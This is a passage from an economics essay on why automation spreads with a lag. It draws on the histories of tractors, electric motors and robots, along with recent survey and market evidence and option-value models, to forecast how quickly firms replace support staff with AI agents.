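*The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, a working paper by Olmstead and Rhode, reports that larger farms were more likely to adopt tractors and that adopting tractors made farms larger. Comparing the sizes of adopters and non-adopters after adoption therefore overstates how much farm size influenced the decision to adopt.

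Many farms used both tractors and horses for years. Early tractors could not work between rows of growing corn without crushing them, so farmers kept horses for that job, just as a support team keeps people for the conversations its agent can't handle. Olmstead and Rhode also point out that horses were capital farmers had already paid for, so a farmer could sensibly work a healthy horse until it died, even if he would then replace it with a tractor. Once they allowed for this, they found that the shift to tractors came far sooner than historians had generally thought.

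### Factories built around a steam engine

Reluctance to scrap working equipment also slowed the electrification of factories. Devine (1983) reports in *From Shafts to Wires* that steam engines provided about 80% of the power driving American factory machinery around 1900. Electric motors overtook them by 1920 and provided about 78% by 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one.

In a steam factory, one engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from them to each machine. At first many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some energy. Devine explains that the bigger gain came from giving each machine its own motor, because factories then got more output from the same capital and labour. Machines no longer had to stand where the shafts ran, so engineers could arrange them in the order of the work. Productivity in American manufacturing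 grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

In 1990 Paul David used the history of factory electrification to suggest why computers had not yet raised productivity. He argued that it did not pay to replace serviceable steam-powered factories, so electricity spread first in fast-growing industries that were building new plants. Suppose a steam factory costs $100,000 a year to run and an electric one costs $70,000, and either costs $400,000 to build, or $40,000 a year at 10% interest. A new company chooses electricity because it costs $110,000 a year in total, compared with $140,000 for steam. A company that already owns a steam factory keeps it, because running it costs $100,000 a year and switching to electricity would cost $110,000.

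The delay in this example comes from a sunk cost. Waiting has no option value because the owner knows future demand exactly. The old factory is cheap to keep because it is already paid for, whereas a firm keeps paying its staff wages. The support team's closest equivalent to the steam engine is its old record system, which works but would cost $2 million to connect to an agent.

If the firm plans to buy a modern record system in three years, and that system would connect to an agent at almost no cost, waiting saves the $2 million cost of connecting the old one. The firm would give up three years of savings at $433,000 a year, worth $1.18 million today if the first year's saving arrives at once. That is less than $2 million, so it should wait. It should connect the old system now only if it expects to keep that system for at least six years. Firms may therefore hand over work when they replace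 their software, for reasons unrelated to uncertain demand.

### Industrial robots at large firms

General Motors put the first industrial robot to work in 1961, and robots are still rare in small factories. The economists Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka studied which Spanish manufacturers adopted robots between 1990 and 2016 and what happened next. The adopters were already larger and more productive than other firms before they bought robots, so the robots can't have caused that difference. This supports the scale view better than the tractor evidence does.

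Firm size could matter for several reasons. Fornino and Manera estimate that installing a robot costs about three times its price, and a large plant can spread the engineering cost over more output. Large firms can also borrow more easily and may have steadier demand. Koch and colleagues did not set out to separate the effect of volatility from the effect of size.

Firms that adopted robots raised their output by 20–25% within four years, and labour's share of their costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. They also employed about 10% more people on average. The job losses came at competitors that had not adopted robots and lost business to those that had, so counting layoffs only at adopting firms would have missed the replacement.

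### Jobs that disappear in recessions

If uncertain demand makes firms wait, automation should slow in bad times. Farm machinery purchases offer some support. Olmstead, in *The Civil War as a Catalyst of Technological Change in Agriculture*, writes that farmers typically bought machines in good years, when they had cash, and waited in bad ones. He also thinks wartime uncertainty must have made families with men in the army reluctant to spend heavily. That may have slowed the growth in purchases, but by one historian's count, farmers still bought about 250,000 reapers and mowers between 1861 and 1865, twice as many as in the five years before.

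More recent evidence suggests instead that recessions can speed up automation. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that since the 1980s essentially all the loss of routine jobs in the United States, such as clerical and assembly work, has happened in recessions. Total employment then recovered slowly because the routine jobs did not come back. Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn studied job advertisements before and after the recession of 2007 to 2009. They found that employers raised their skill and education requirements most in the cities the recession hit hardest, and that requirements there were still higher at the end of 2015. The increase accompanied more capital investment and was largest in routine office jobs. Hershbein and Kahn conclude that the recession sped up the move to machines that do routine work.

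These findings are evidence against the simple claim that bad times delay automation, but they are consistent with the option model. In the support team example, a firm that would otherwise have to recruit twelve people installs an agent once it would save about $225,000 a year, while a firm with a full team waits until it would save $312,000. If the agent would save $280,000, a firm with a full team keeps everyone until a slump, dismisses twelve people, and then installs the agent instead of rehiring when customers return.

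A slump also makes it cheaper to reorganise. The three-year redesign that occupied four support staff had a break-even saving of $322,000 a year. If the four would otherwise have been idle for all three years, their time costs the firm nothing extra, and the break-even saving falls to $266,000 a year.

A company that installs software during a boom may also keep its surplus clerks until a recession gives it a reason to cut costs. Job losses would then cluster in recessions even if installations did not, so we cannot tell from Jaimovich and Siu's finding alone when firms automate. Hershbein and Kahn's evidence on investment is more direct, though it compares harder-hit places with others and does not show that total investment rose during the recession.

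The pattern may also be specific to the United States. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels examined 71 recessions in 17 developed countries between 1970 and 2011. After recent recessions, industries with more routine work or more exposure to robots regained jobs no more slowly than other industries. Other countries were automating too, so technology can't fully explain the slow American recoveries.

Farmers who put off buying a reaper were often short of cash. AI agents sold under usage pricing need little cash up front, which removes one reason bad times slowed automation in the past. A recession would still reduce the savings from an agent, since fewer customers would write in.

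### Which wave AI agents resemble

| Wave | Explanation with the best support | Like AI agents | Unlike AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone switching | Scale and reorganisation | Other work depended on the task | One monopolist owned the equipment |
| Reapers | Better machines, then scale | Users could pay by the amount of work | Everyone needed the machine in the same weeks |
| Tractors | Better machines and higher wages | The old and new ways worked side by side | Farmers were replacing horses they owned |
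| Electric motors | Reorganisation, once old plant wore out | The largest gains came from redesign | Redesign could mean a new building |
| Industrial robots | Scale and adjustment costs | Firms replaced paid staff | Each robot needed physical installation |

The table leaves out option value because none of these studies compared employers of the same size with steadier and more volatile demand. Some of the evidence is also consistent with waiting. For example, farmers who put off buying early tractors may have been waiting for better ones, as well as finding the current ones too expensive.

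These cases also understate how fast technology spreads, since historians are drawn to puzzling delays. Feigenbaum and Gross mention hybrid seed corn, which farmers adopted quickly wherever it suited local conditions, and vaccines and antibiotics, which spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century. None of these required users to change much else. Farmers also bought hybrid seed every year, so those who disliked it could switch back the next spring.

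Adopting an agent that only resets passwords is more like adopting hybrid seed than automating a telephone exchange, because the firm can try it on a few customers, pay by use and stop at any time. Adopting an agent that replaces twelve people is closer to automating an exchange, because refunds, billing, complaints and staff schedules all depend on how the team works. Even so, adoption will probably be faster than it was at AT&T, which spent decades improving its own switches and then had to rebuild its network town by town. AI companies improve their models for all customers at once. AT&T's order of adoption is the part of its experience most likely to be repeated, with large sites automating first and many small ones following gradually.

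## How firms have behaved since generative AI arrived

Historical records of reapers, tractors and telephone exchanges don't show how unsure each buyer was about future work. In recent surveys, managers report their own uncertainty, so economists can check whether it holds back investment in general before checking whether it holds back investment in AI.

The US Census Bureau asked managers at about 25,000 manufacturing plants how uncertain they were about their plant's future. Plants whose managers were two standard deviations more uncertain, roughly the gap between a confident manager and a doubtful one, invested about 6% less. That is about three weeks of a year's spending, so ordinary uncertainty looks too weak to explain delays of several years. But this average could include a few large projects that managers delayed for much longer.

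Employment and sales also grew more slowly at uncertain plants, so poor business may have caused both the uncertainty and the lower investment. But these plants also used more rented equipment and temporary workers, which a declining plant would normally cut first because they are the easiest to give up. A plant that wanted to keep its choices open would use more of them, so this evidence supports the option argument more directly than the 6% does. *Measuring the Effects of Firm Uncertainty on Economic Activity* (Handley and Li, 2020) used companies' mandatory filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to measure uncertainty, and also found large effects on investment.

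If firms treat AI as they treat equipment, uncertain firms should readily pay for AI by use, which is like renting, and avoid spending $2 million to connect an agent to old record systems.

### Investment after the release of ChatGPT

According to Tewari, *Awaiting the Prompt?* (Gandhi, Kedia and colleagues, 2026) mainly finds that firms with workforces more exposed to generative AI reduced their investment after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The paper attributes this to the option to wait, since firms did not yet know what the technology would cost them or do for them.

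*Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* (Gandhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, tracks American companies' bonds from 2021 to 2024, two years on either side of the release. A company's credit spread is the extra interest it pays compared with the US government. After the release, each additional standard deviation of workforce exposure was associated with a spread nearly 8 basis points (0.08 percentage points) wider. Yet the same companies' share prices rose.

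The paper explains the contradiction by treating ChatGPT as a new option to restructure the workforce, with unknown costs, chances of success and effects on competition. A wider range of outcomes helps shareholders, who keep the gains and can lose no more than their stake. It hurts lenders, who never receive more than the agreed interest but may lose their money. Option prices implied more volatile shares at exposed companies, and analysts disagreed more about those companies' future profits. The paper found no effect when it repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out a year earlier.

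This is good evidence that ChatGPT made the future of exposed firms less certain. Higher borrowing costs alone would not have stopped many projects. An extra 8 basis points on the support team's $2 million installation adds only $1,600 a year, compared with a break-even saving of $200,000. If investment fell because of AI, uncertainty is a more plausible cause than borrowing costs.

But investment may have fallen for other reasons. In late 2022, interest rates were rising quickly and the pandemic boom in technology was ending, and both may have affected companies with many staff exposed to AI, such as software firms, more than others. Accounting could also explain some of the fall. Firms usually record rented AI as an operating cost, so a firm that moved from its own servers to rented ones would report less investment even if it had postponed nothing. A firm that expects to employ fewer office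 staff also needs fewer desks and computers, even if it is sure of its plans. Investment that firms merely postponed should return once they learn more about AI, but spending on equipment they no longer need should not.

Later data do not show a continuing freeze. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) measured how closely each American company's share price moved with growth in AI use. A company one standard deviation more exposed to AI in general increased its capital spending about 9% faster. After controlling for this general exposure, they found no significant link between exposure to AI agents and investment. But the companies whose shares rise with AI use probably include some that build or supply data centres, and their spending is weak evidence of whether a retailer is ready to automate its support desk.

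*The Option Value of Waiting* (Yue and Zhou, 2025) examines AI investment, exposure to uncertainty, organisational learning and how markets value firms. Tewari cites it, along with the study by Gandhi, Kedia and colleagues, as evidence that uncertainty makes waiting more valuable. Stock prices can show that investors value flexibility, but not that managers delayed investing for that reason.

*Market Feedback about Emerging Technologies* finds that firms adjust their AI investment after seeing how the stock market reacts to their announcements, and do so more when they face greater uncertainty. An announcement costs little and lets a firm collect outside opinion before it has spent most of the money. Like a pilot, it also gives firms an option besides installing the technology or waiting.

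Investors may also demand a higher return from firms that invest in AI. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and Firms' Systematic Risk*, found that such firms' shares became more sensitive to movements in the stock market, whereas investment in robots, other IT or research had no similar effect. If this led the support team's owners to require 11% a year instead of 10%, the break-even saving would rise from $200,000 to $220,000, regardless of how predictable the number of customer messages was. A firm that delayed investing because of the higher rate would look the same from outside as one that was waiting for more information.

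### Wide use, shallow use

Estimates of how many American firms use AI range from about a fifth to more than three-quarters.

| Measure | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 17.3% | November 2025 |
| The same | 24.6% | September–October 2026 |
| The same, firms with 250 or more staff | 40.7% | October 2026 release |
| Workers who used generative AI for work | about 41% | November 2025 |
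| Executives who said their firm used AI | 78% | November 2025–January 2026 |
| Businesses that paid for an AI product or service | more than half | September 2026 |

The first three rows come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, as compiled by Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* and Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The figure for workers is from Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), and the one for executives is from NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026). The share that paid is from FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) and seems to be based on customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, who probably buy new software sooner than the average employer.

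The Census figure is low partly because it counts every firm equally, regardless of size. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of firms used AI, but weighting each firm by its number of employees raised the share to 32%. The Bureau also broadened its question in November 2025, from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, so a chart that joins the two series shows a jump caused by the new question.

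Firms have started using AI about when they said they would. According to Federal Reserve (2026) figures, around 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use it within six months, and the adoption rate at the end of June matched. In spring 2026, firms' plans implied a rate of about 22% by autumn, and the actual rate was 24.6%. If firms had kept putting off the decision, use would have repeatedly fallen short of plans. Firms therefore do not seem to be delaying their first use of AI, which is what the option argument predicts for something that costs little and is easy to drop.

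Most firms that use AI use it in limited ways. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of them use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66% use it only to help people with tasks. Among firms that have used AI to replace some tasks, 71% have replaced only a small number. About 117,000 businesses answered the survey, roughly a tenth of those the Bureau asked, and firms with nothing to report about AI may have been less likely to respond.

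Executives also use AI only lightly. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, for an average of an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten said it had made no difference to their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years.

The Census Bureau has twice asked firms whether AI changed their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok (2026) compares the two rounds in *AI and Employment*.

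| | December 2023–February 2024 | November 2025–February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | about 5% | about 18% |
| AI increased employment | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| AI reduced employment | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

The last three rows are probably shares of the firms that use AI, because *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, reports employment changes at about 5% of AI-using firms in the earlier survey. If so, the share of all American firms where AI had cut jobs rose from about 0.13% to 0.36%. That share is still very small, and part of the rise came from the broader question.

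In the earlier survey, about 12% of firms using AI thought it would soon change their employment. Two years later, only 4.3% said it had, although most respondents had started using AI in between. Firms therefore overestimated how soon AI would change their staff numbers, but predicted quite accurately how many of them would use it. One would expect this gap if installing AI on a small scale is cheap and replacing people with it is hard. Neither survey shows whether replacement was hard because the costs were sunk, because redesign was slow, or because the AI wasn't good enough.

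### Fewer hires before fewer staff

If firms value the chance to change their minds, they should first take the steps that are easiest to undo. They would try an agent on a few tasks, stop filling vacancies and let people leave before dismissing anyone.

Borri and colleagues provide the most direct test, using data from the model marketplace OpenRouter. They counted the text that models processed in responses that ended by calling a software tool, a sign that the model was acting as an agent. This text rose from 8.5% of OpenRouter's volume in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later. They estimated how strongly each company's shares moved with the weekly growth in this agent use, and compared the results with 34.8 million job advertisements by 1,784 listed companies.

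Companies one standard deviation more exposed to agents advertised 2.1% fewer jobs than less exposed companies over the next six months, and 3.2% fewer over nine. The gap was larger after Anthropic released version 2.0 of its coding agent, Claude Code, at the end of September 2025. Borri and colleagues measured each company's exposure just before the release. They found no difference in job advertising beforehand, but 4.7% slower growth at more exposed companies in the six months afterwards. The fall was in junior and mid-level jobs, with no significant effect on senior jobs or jobs that asked for six or more years' experience.

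A share price reflects what investors believe about a company, which may not match how much the company uses agents. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and it serves developers more than support managers. The effect was largest in the health industry, where a one-standard-deviation difference in exposure was associated with 7.5% slower growth in job advertisements, and it is unclear why health companies should react most. Some evidence supports the measure, as companies with higher exposure were more likely to mention AI agents in their later filings and earnings calls.

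Other evidence also points to hiring. Borri and colleagues cite payroll research by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who found weaker employment growth among young workers in exposed occupations, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. They also cite Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, who found that junior employment at firms that had begun recruiting people to integrate generative AI fell relative to other firms. The second finding is closely relevant to replacement because a firm that hires integrators has started to pay the sunk part of the cost.

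Executives expect the same pattern to continue. In the four-country survey, they predicted that AI would cut employment by 0.7% over three years, about two-thirds of it through reduced hiring. A firm with 1,000 employees would lose seven jobs, four or five of them because it hired fewer people. Baslandze and colleagues found that large American firms expected AI to reduce their workforces, while small ones expected modest gains. They also found that clerical jobs were declining as demand for skilled technical staff grew.

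Some replacement happens without any decision by the firm. In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans, Epoch AI found that one in five used AI for work they once gave to a coworker or contractor. This is among the easiest kinds of replacement to reverse, because a designer who stops commissioning illustrations can start again the next week.

Working hours are easier to change than staff numbers. Reyes (2026), in *Uncertainty*, built an index of uncertainty about AI from more than 34,000 newspaper articles and estimated what happened to the American economy after unexpected rises in the index that coincided with events such as a major model release. Hours worked fell by nearly 0.2% and recovered after about ten months. Hourly pay fell by about 0.1% and stayed lower, while total employment barely changed.

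Reyes argues that this is not mainly because firms postpone hiring or investment. In his account, the threat of automation weakens workers in wage bargaining, and because hiring and training costs are partly sunk, firms cut hours before they cut staff. The second mechanism is close to the option argument, except that the investment a firm is reluctant to abandon is its workers rather than its machines. The estimates are also a weak test of how firms treat agents. They end in April 2025, before agents accounted for much AI use, and the study measures output by industrial production, which leaves out most office work.

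A hiring freeze does not prove that a firm is keeping its options open. Suppose the agent can do the work of twelve of the support team's twenty people from its first day, and six people leave each year. If the firm doesn't replace the people who leave, it takes two years to reach eight people and pays surplus staff about $504,000 in the meantime. Dismissing the twelve at once would cost $126,000 in severance. Even if the agent then failed and the firm spent $200,000 recruiting a new team, the total would be only $326,000. On these numbers, the chance to reverse the decision does not justify moving so slowly.

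Firms must have other reasons to prefer attrition. The agent may take over the work gradually, for example if its resolution rate rises by a point a month, so that fewer staff are surplus at any time. Firms also need people to write down the refund policy and check the agent's answers, and experienced support staff are the obvious choice. Dismissals also damage morale and reputation. The first two reasons are part of the reorganisation view, which predicts hiring freezes just as the option view does.

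Layoffs in the technology sector rose from about 95,000 in 2024 to more than 170,000 in 2025, according to counts cited in Gandhi and colleagues' bond study, and companies often named AI as a reason. Companies that hired too many people during the pandemic have a motive to blame AI, because investors would rather hear about AI than about overhiring. Employment totals, on the other hand, can understate AI's effect. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found in data from 2010 to 2023 that demand for labour fell where AI could do more of workers' tasks. According to Borri and colleagues' summary, adopting firms offset much of the effect on employment by growing and by moving staff to other tasks.

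### Companies that took people back

A few companies have replaced staff with AI and then publicly changed course. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was again recruiting people for customer service, in remote and flexible jobs. He said it had put too much weight on cost, and quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant, and by late 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents.

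Klarna's reversal was therefore partial. The company now uses AI for routine work and people, whose hours it can change, for the rest. The reversal cost little because outside contractors had employed most of its human agents, so Klarna had few of its own staff to dismiss and rehire.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a round of AI-related job cuts within weeks. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced incoming calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime to handle them. In August the bank apologised, said it had not properly considered the needs of the business, and let the staff keep their jobs. It had acted on a few weeks of data, and in Bernanke's model having so little information gives an investor more reason to wait.

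In other cases, replacement seems to have lasted. IBM said in 2023 that it would slow or pause hiring for back-office work such as human resources. Two years later its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred human resources staff, while total employment had grown because IBM was hiring more programmers and salespeople. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that its support staff had fallen from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce said it had stopped filling support vacancies and moved hundreds of people to other jobs. Both companies sell AI agents, so they benefit from describing replacement as a success, and a year or two is a short time to judge whether it will last.

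IBM and Salesforce both relied on vacancies and transfers, whereas the Australian bank started with redundancies. That contrast fits the advice to take reversible steps first, but four well-known companies are too few to establish a rule. Reversals also get more news coverage than replacements that last, and nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of replacements that firms later undo.

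These cases also involve uncertainty about how well agents do the work, whereas Dixit's model concerns uncertainty about volume. With the support team's numbers, the model puts the two thresholds so far apart that a firm would rarely go back. Klarna changed course within about fifteen months because of quality rather than a collapse in demand. An employer that misjudges an agent may find out from complaints in the first few months, which makes early reversals more common than the model implies.

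### Reasons that look like waiting

Managers who hold back give several reasons, but few cite volatile demand. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, describes a private dinner for human resources executives. One had inherited a $10 million AI bill without a clear account of what the money had paid for, and others thought entire workflows might need redesigning first. Banks worry that an agent might buy something a customer did not want and leave them liable. Rob Hornby of the consulting firm AlixPartners told Peck that firms that fear liability are simply stopping.

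Liability may lead a bank to hold off on installing an agent for two different reasons, which are hard to tell apart from outside. The bank may expect to pay liability costs, in which case the agent saves less than it seems to and the bank is right not to install it soon. Or a court or regulator may settle the question of liability within a few years, in which case a bank that holds off is waiting for information, as in the option model.

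PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) describes a similar limit. In a May 2026 survey of 60 technology executives at American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, all of the wholesalers, 90% of the retailers and 85% of the construction firms let agents look up information but not act on it. None allowed an agent to act fully on its own. The wholesalers still used AI in 35 of the 75 tasks that the survey covered. Firms may choose read-only access because it is the easiest use of an agent to reverse, or because they think agents make too many mistakes. The sample is so small that the 5% of retailers that allowed some action, with human approval, may be a single company.

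All three explanations for delay predict widespread but shallow use of AI, more use at large firms, and firms cutting hiring before they dismiss workers. The explanation that agents are not yet good enough predicts much the same. Like the studies of earlier automation waves, none of these studies compares firms with steady demand to similar firms with volatile demand. The option view predicts that both groups rent AI at about the same rate, but that those with volatile demand hold back from connecting agents to their core systems.

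The Census Bureau has asked manufacturers how uncertain they were, and it asks employers of every kind how they use AI. Linking the answers for the same firms would be a first step toward studying how uncertainty affects replacement, but manufacturers use less AI than most employers, and the sample of plants that had replaced workers would be small.

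## From the models to a forecast

Nobody has yet linked firms' uncertainty to their use of agents, so a forecaster has to use the option model to calculate how long uncertainty delays replacement. The hurdle ratio from McDonald and Siegel's formula gives how far above break-even the saving must be before a firm adopts agents, and the delay is the time the saving takes to grow from break-even to that level.

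### Turning a threshold into a date

If the yearly saving grows at a steady rate *g*, it rises by the hurdle ratio *H* after *T* years, where (1 + *g*)^*T* = *H*. Taking logarithms gives

*T* = ln *H*/ln(1 + *g*).

The table applies this to the three hurdle ratios for a 10% discount rate.

| Volatility | Hurdle ratio | Delay in years at 10% growth | At 50% growth | At 100% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
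| 10% | 1.25 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.56 | 4.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 2.38 | 9.1 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

Volatility that delays a firm by nine years when savings grow slowly delays it by little more than a year when they double annually. Faster growth in savings does not shorten a long redesign, such as the three years the support team might need to rearrange its work.

These hurdle ratios are for a firm that expects no growth in the saving, and expected growth raises them. At 20% volatility and 3% growth, the saving has to double from $140,000 to $280,000 a year, which takes about 23 years. A firm certain of the growth would still wait about 12 years, until the saving reached $200,000, so uncertainty adds about 11 years.

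A firm that expected 10% growth forever would install when the saving reached about $242,000, two years after it passed $200,000. The table gives 4.7 years for the same firm, so it probably overstates how much delay uncertainty adds when firms expect growth. The 50% and 100% columns can describe only bursts of growth lasting a few years, because a saving that always grew faster than the discount rate would have infinite value.

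The saving also grows more slowly as the agent's price approaches zero. Suppose an agent's answer costs $7 at first, the same as a person's, and the price halves every year. On the support team's 72,000 resolved conversations, the saving is $252,000 after one year and $378,000 after two, and can never exceed $504,000. The installation breaks even after about nine months. A firm with 20% volatility installs eight months after that point. A firm with 40% volatility installs more than three years after it, because the last part of the saving arrives slowly. If its threshold were above $504,000, price cuts alone would never lead it to install, and the agent would have to resolve more conversations.

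Falling installation costs also shorten the delay, because they lower the threshold while the saving rises. If the saving grows by 10% a year and the installation cost falls by 20% a year, the delay shrinks from 4.7 years to 1.4. But a firm that expects the cost to fall has another reason to wait. The formula also assumes that an installed agent gets every later improvement. If it gets few of them, the firm should wait longer.

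### Many firms, many dates

Firms reach their thresholds at different times, and a forecaster can build an adoption curve from these dates. Suppose many firms could each install an agent for $2 million. The median support team has forty people, and about two-thirds of teams have between twenty and eighty, with sizes following a bell curve on a log scale. A third of the firms have a volatility of 10%, a third 20% and a third 40%, regardless of size. The agent initially saves $1,250 a year per team member. This saving grows by 50% a year and reaches about $21,400 by year 7, close to what Fin's prices imply for the support team now.

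A firm installs once its team size multiplied by the saving per member reaches its threshold, which is $250,000, $312,000 or $476,000. Without uncertainty, the threshold would be only $200,000. The first four columns of percentages show the share of firms that have installed.

| Year | If nothing were uncertain | Firms with 10% volatility | Firms with 40% volatility | All firms | Share of support staff at firms that have installed |
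|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 2 | 20% | 12% | 2% | 7% | 21% |
| 4 | 63% | 51% | 18% | 36% | 61% |
| 6 | 93% | 88% | 60% | 76% | 91% |
| 8 | 100% | 99% | 92% | 96% | 99% |

The curve is S-shaped, with a slow start, a fast middle and a slow finish. This shape comes mostly from the spread of team sizes, since the column without uncertainty has it too. An S-shaped curve in real data would therefore not be evidence that firms were waiting for information. Uncertainty delays the date when half the firms have installed agents from year 3.4 to year 4.7.

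Large teams install first, so the share of staff affected is higher than the share of firms that have installed. In year 4, 36% of firms have installed, but they employ 61% of the staff. Lashkari and colleagues' projection for computer vision has the same pattern.

Adoption dates will vary more than the table shows, because the table is based on every firm's saving growing smoothly. With 40% volatility, some firms' savings slump for years. If savings grow by 10% a year on average, about half of the firms that wait for a saving of 2.38 times break-even reach it within nine years, and about a third are still waiting after twenty.

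A forecaster can also assume an S-curve for adoption instead of deriving one. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) does this for 236 occupations, assuming that adoption is fastest in the San Francisco Bay Area and slower in Seattle and New York. It predicts moderate risk across many information-processing jobs, not mass layoffs. The risk scores differ by region because of the assumed adoption speeds, so the forecast can't explain why firms in one region would adopt agents sooner.

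### How published forecasts treat the lag

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of the world economy, models how investment in AI affects output. Spending on chips and research increases computing power, which raises the share of tasks that AI can do. An imaginary planner decides how much to invest and which tasks to give to AI, aiming to maximize the value people get from consumption over time. How quickly AI takes over tasks depends mainly on the gap between the computing power needed to automate the first tasks and the computing power needed to automate all of them.

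The model includes adjustment costs, but they apply to building up machines and computing power. To add *I* to an existing stock of capital *K* in a year, the planner must spend

*I* + *aI*²/(2*K*),

where *a* sets how expensive it is to hurry. If *a* is two years, adding 10% to the stock costs 11% of its value, and adding 50% costs 75%. This slows the construction of data centres. It has nothing to do with connecting an agent to a firm's records. In GATE a task that AI can do may stay with people because computing power is scarce, but not because an employer hasn't reorganised its work.

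GATE also has an optional setting in which the planner is uncertain how automation depends on computing power. The planner considers several possible relationships, which are the same up to a point, after which all but one level off before AI can do everything. As AI improves, the planner rules some out. This uncertainty can delay investment, much as in the option argument, but it is about how far AI will progress, not how much work one firm will have. The setting always ends in full automation because the modellers assume that the true relationship reaches it.

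*Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the costs as internal to the firm. It links American firms' reports of AI use to workers' tax records and fits a model in which AI learns from data that workers generate. A firm can partly automate a job, keeping the worker and using data for some of the skills, or fully automate it and dismiss the worker. Either way, it pays an "adoption cost" for as long as it uses AI, fitted at 46% of output.

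The table shows where their model economy settles after each change.

| Change | Jobs partly automated | Jobs fully automated | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 17% | 4.5% |
| Adoption costs fall by 90% | 96% | 13% | 4.4% |
| AI can replace nine times as much of workers' skills | 93% | 19% | 6.3% |
| Data stay useful much longer | 2% | 41% | 6.2% |
| AI can replace nine times as much, and is a perfect substitute for workers' other skills | 0% | 15% | 14.8% |

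Cheaper adoption leads firms to keep workers and automate part of their jobs. A firm that keeps the worker pays the adoption cost on everything the worker and the AI produce together, so a cut in that cost helps partial automation more than full automation. The firm also keeps collecting data and can still automate fully later, whereas dismissing the worker is final, so the option value comes from keeping the worker rather than from the installation.

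The adoption cost itself is a running cost, so it gives a firm no reason to wait for steadier demand. In the model, firms can even resell their data when they close. Chequer and colleagues have adoption costs fall by 90% over the twenty years to 2042, extending the 4% yearly fall they infer for 2022 to 2026. But a 4% yearly fall compounds to only about 56% over twenty years, and reaching 90% would take about 11% a year. Their job data end in 2023, before firms had today's kind of agents. Their result that workers stay valuable depends heavily on how well AI and people complement each other, as the last row shows.

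Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, treat the lag as a separate input. Their model of the American economy takes five paths as given, including the share of tasks AI can affect, how widely people use it for those tasks, and how much of that use replaces workers. They attach no probabilities to their three scenarios. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), the share of all tasks done with AI by 2030 is 4% in the modest scenario, where unemployment barely changes; 12% in the substantial one, where unemployment reaches 4.6%; and nearly a third in the extreme one, where unemployment reaches almost 12%.

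The substantial scenario describes a lag most clearly. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a companion page by the same team, describes AI that could do half of all knowledge work by 2030 while people still do most of that work without it. Knowledge workers hold about 62% of jobs. If they also do about 62% of tasks, AI could do 31% of all tasks and is used for 12%, or about two in five of the tasks it could do. The model can't show whether firms are waiting for steadier demand, a redesign or a larger team before using AI for the rest, because its users choose the rate of diffusion.

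Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Korinek and colleagues point out that the small effects on jobs so far fit either a modest future or the very beginning of an extreme one. Similarly, in year 2 of the example above, 7% of firms have installed agents, but a forecaster who saw only that year could not tell whether half would do so within three years or fifteen.

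Experts who forecast directly also expect a lag. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent prediction records. The median member of every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but only small falls in the share of people in the labour force, in line with population ageing and similar trends. The median forecast for economic growth was 2.5% a year in every group. The average economist put a 61% chance on moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. The answers do not show how many years of delay each person expected, and a forecaster could also expect small effects on jobs because AI creates new work.

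*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Anthropic, suggests that people disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about what would follow. Respondents estimated how much of their present job AI could do by 2030. More than half of Anthropic's staff answered 80% or more, compared with 5% of American workers. In both groups, those who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Neither group had any special knowledge of how long employers take to install agents.

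### Have capability and revenue outrun replacement?

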